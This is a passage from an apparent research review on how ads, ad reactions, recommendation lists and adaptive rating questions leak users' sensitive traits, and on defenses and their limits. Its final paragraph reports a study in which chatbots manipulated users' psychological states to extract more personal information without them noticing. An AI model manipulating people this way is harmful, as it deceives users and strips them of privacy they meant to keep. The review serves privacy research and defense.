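| Education | 43% | 44% | 22% | 42% |
| Party preference, five options | 35% | 42% | 3% | 37% |
| Income, twelve bands | 10% | 9% | 9% | 16% |

The study's baseline is very easy to beat for some traits. For gender, the baseline is to guess "woman" every time, because Australia has slightly more women than men, but 64% of these participants were men. For party, it is to guess "Liberal" every time, the larger party in Australia's main conservative alliance, which only 28 of the 891 participants preferred. Always guessing "Labor" would have been right 37% of the time, and the predictions from ads were only four or five percentage points more accurate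 than that. The study also had too few conservatives to show how well the method would identify them.

The results for gender and age are much stronger. Chen, Tag and colleagues also report macro F1, a score that counts both missed and false identifications in each group and then weights the groups equally. For gender, the model scored 76% on both accuracy and macro F1. With 318 women and 554 men, this is possible only if it recognised nearly all the women and about 63% of the men, a balanced accuracy of roughly 0.8. For age, the model's predictions were off by slightly less than one band on average, compared with 1.6 bands for always guessing the middle one.

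The model picked the right income band no more often than chance. Its guesses were off by 2.8 bands on average, compared with 3.1 for always guessing a middle band, so the ads gave at most a rough idea of what someone earns.

Chen, Tag and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs only a short period of observation, but the single-session results don't support this well. For gender and party, the model was right less often than it would have been by always giving the sample's most common answer. Its age guesses were off by an average of 1.64 bands, no better than always guessing the middle band. These comparisons assume that each group contributed sessions in proportion to its size. Employment is the main exception, at 48% against 42% for always answering "full time". The 57% in the table applies only to the analysis of whole histories, which left out retired people.

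### Six human judges

The researchers also gave 100 of the sessions to six people and to several language models. The people looked at the ads themselves, while the models received written descriptions.

| Trait | Six judges, average | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74% | 60% | 76% | 75% |
| Age | 22% | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| Employment | 38% | 51% | 51% | 53% |
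| Education | 34% | 47% | 46% | 51% |
| Party preference | 25% | 32% | 25% | 31% |
| Income | 9% | 6% | 11% | 8% |

With only 100 sessions, a difference of a few points could easily be chance. The models' larger lead on education may come mostly from giving common answers more often. On macro F1, which doesn't reward favoring common answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 26% and the judges 25%. The judges may not have guessed that more than three quarters of the participants had degrees. For party preference, always answering "Labor" would have beaten the judges and every model.

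The difference in time and cost is much clearer. The judges needed about two hours for the 100 sessions, or $40 at the wage the researchers assumed. Gemini 2.0 Flash did the work in 138 seconds for 18 cents. An attacker could afford to run a model on the ads of thousands of people, even if they would never pay someone to study a stranger's ads.

The ads date from 2021 to 2023, and Meta removed its sensitive targeting categories in early 2022, but the study doesn't compare ads from before and after that change. The newest model tested came out in 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. On the same 100 sessions, accuracy for gender rose from 60% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 76% with GPT-5, so the whole-history results might also improve with a newer model. Accuracy for party didn't rise, perhaps because seven ads contain too little political information for any model to infer it.

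Someone who has only hidden past actions is still exposed to this kind of attack. Cloaking a few Likes can take a person out of one advertiser's audience, but other advertisers can still target them using the remaining data, and the delivery system can skew who sees an ad even when its targeting is neutral. The attacker can also combine weak evidence from hundreds of ads. When the researchers shuffled the order of the sessions, accuracy for gender fell only from 75% to 70%, so most of the information lay in which ads a person got. Turning off personalised ads, where a platform allows it, should help more than hiding a few Likes, though the study didn't test either.

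### Reacting to an ad

A user can also reveal a trait by responding to an ad. The advertiser knows whom the ad was aimed at, so if a named person visibly likes or comments on it, that person probably belongs to the target group. One reaction is weak evidence, but an advertiser can gather more by running many campaigns with different targets.

Li (2026), in *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads*, tested trait inference on simulated users whose traits were known. After 160 campaigns, the advertiser could infer a sensitive trait with an AUC of about 0.64, or 0.65 if users reacted more often. If scores for people with and without the trait follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.64 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of only about 0.60. Real users' traits might be easier or harder to infer, because the result depends on how strongly the simulation ties users' reactions to the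 trait.

Hiding old Likes doesn't help here, because the reaction is new and the advertiser sees it directly. A platform can stop the leak by giving advertisers only reaction totals, without names. Li found that hiding some types of reaction, or revealing names only at random, also reduced the leak.

### What a recommendation list gives away

Recommendations can leak traits in the same way as ads. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* tests this with lists of 20 recommendations. A neural network that saw only the lists got gender right for 68–71% of MovieLens users, depending on how many other users' genders it could learn from. The best result, 76%, also required information about the films and other users' viewing records.

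Since 72% of MovieLens users are men, always answering "man" would have been right more often than the network that saw only the lists. The lists probably still contain some information about gender. The study reports an F1 of 0.64 for this network, and if that is macro F1, always answering "man" would score only about 0.42.

The study also tested FairMI, a recommender designed to keep private traits out of its embeddings. Accuracy in guessing gender from the lists alone fell to about 57%, but the attacker with extra information still reached 72–74%. The study treats this as evidence that FairMI gives only partial protection. But always guessing "man" would do about as well, so these figures don't show how much information about gender was left.

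### Altering the list before release

A platform could disguise its recommendation lists before anyone sees them. In the same study, replacing some recommendations with others from the same category lowered the accuracy of gender predictions on MovieLens only from 75.2% to 74.9%. This makes sense because such swaps leave the mix of genres unchanged, and Strucks could predict gender well from that mix alone.

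Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, replaced recommendations with films chosen at random from the whole catalogue. The results are preliminary and cover only gender and lists of ten films. "Quality kept" is the total of the recommender's own scores for the films on the altered list, as a share of the original list's total.

| Original films kept | Yahoo, gender accuracy | Yahoo, quality kept | MovieLens, gender accuracy | MovieLens, quality kept |
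|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| 7 | 69% | 81% | 65% | 86% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% | 60% | 77% |
| 3 | 66% | 55% | 57% | 67% |
| 0 | 51% | 34% | 52% | 52% |

On the Yahoo data, replacing seven of the ten films removed only a quarter of the attacker's advantage over a random list, so the three remaining original films were enough to preserve most of the signal. The same change removed about three quarters of the advantage on MovieLens, but that result is less certain because each test used only about 100 people. Shuffling the ten films without replacing any made little difference on Yahoo but lowered accuracy to 65% on MovieLens, so the order of a list may also carry some information.

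Hayder tested an attacker who sees one list per person. An attacker who saw a new list every day might do better, because films that suit the user would tend to reappear while the random ones changed. The platform could keep the same random films each day, but users would then keep getting the same bad suggestions.

Differential privacy has a similar problem with repeated lists. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, explain that privacy loss adds up with every list a system releases, so the noise has to grow with the number of lists. To keep the total ε at 1 over a year of daily lists, a platform that simply adds up the losses would have to keep each list's ε below 0.003. Parsarad and Wagner warn that so much noise can make recommendations effectively unusable.

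Only the platform can make these changes. A user who hides past actions may get different recommendations, but those can still reveal a trait if the remaining actions point to it.

### Recommenders that ask revealing questions

The attackers described so far could use only what the system happened to show. Bhagat and colleagues studied a recommender designed to learn a new user's trait by choosing which items to ask them to rate. Services often ask new users for ratings to learn what they like, so the user has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

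The recommender uses the same model of ratings as Ioannidis and colleagues' midpoint protocol, in which each film has a number for the gap between two groups' ratings. The simpler of the two strategies, MaxGap, asks about the films with the largest gaps first. The other, whose faster version is called IncFBC, chooses each question based on the user's earlier answers. For every film it hasn't asked about, it considers the ratings the user might give and how confidently the trait could be inferred from each. It then asks about the film whose rating is expected to leave the lowest risk of a wrong guess.

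How well ratings reveal a user's gender depends on which films the user rated. As an invented example, suppose women rate one set of films a full star higher than men on average, and another set only 0.2 stars higher. Individual ratings vary independently around these averages with a standard deviation of one star. Ten ratings from the first set would then identify a user's gender correctly 94% of the time, compared with 62% for ten ratings from the second set.

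Bhagat and colleagues tested the strategies by revealing people's existing ratings one at a time, as if each person were answering questions. They tried to infer gender, age group and, for a set of television ratings, whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. With ten questions, IncFBC classified people 3–20% more accurately than the other methods, depending on the data. With 20 questions, it came reasonably close to methods that used all of a person's ratings. On MovieLens, those methods had AUCs of 0.81–0.87 for gender. MaxGap did about as well as IncFBC for gender on MovieLens and for political party, presumably because a few items divided the groups sharply.

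The questions hardly harmed the recommendations. Errors in predicted ratings were close to those from asking about films in random order, so users would be unlikely to notice anything wrong. The study shows that a service could do this but does not show that any service has done it.

This kind of attack is especially a problem for people who delete their history. Without past ratings, they look like new users, so a service has a good excuse to ask them questions. Their answers replace some of the evidence they deleted. They could decline to answer, or use the midpoint protocol if the service cooperated.

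Chatbots can also draw out information that people haven't volunteered. *Power of Words* (2025) reports a study with 84 people in which chatbots that adapted their way of talking to the user's psychological state obtained 205% more of the targeted information. The participants didn't notice the manipulation and rated these chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. If a company uses chatbot conversations to choose ads, as Meta does, a user who has hidden old Likes to conceal a trait could still reveal it in a chat.
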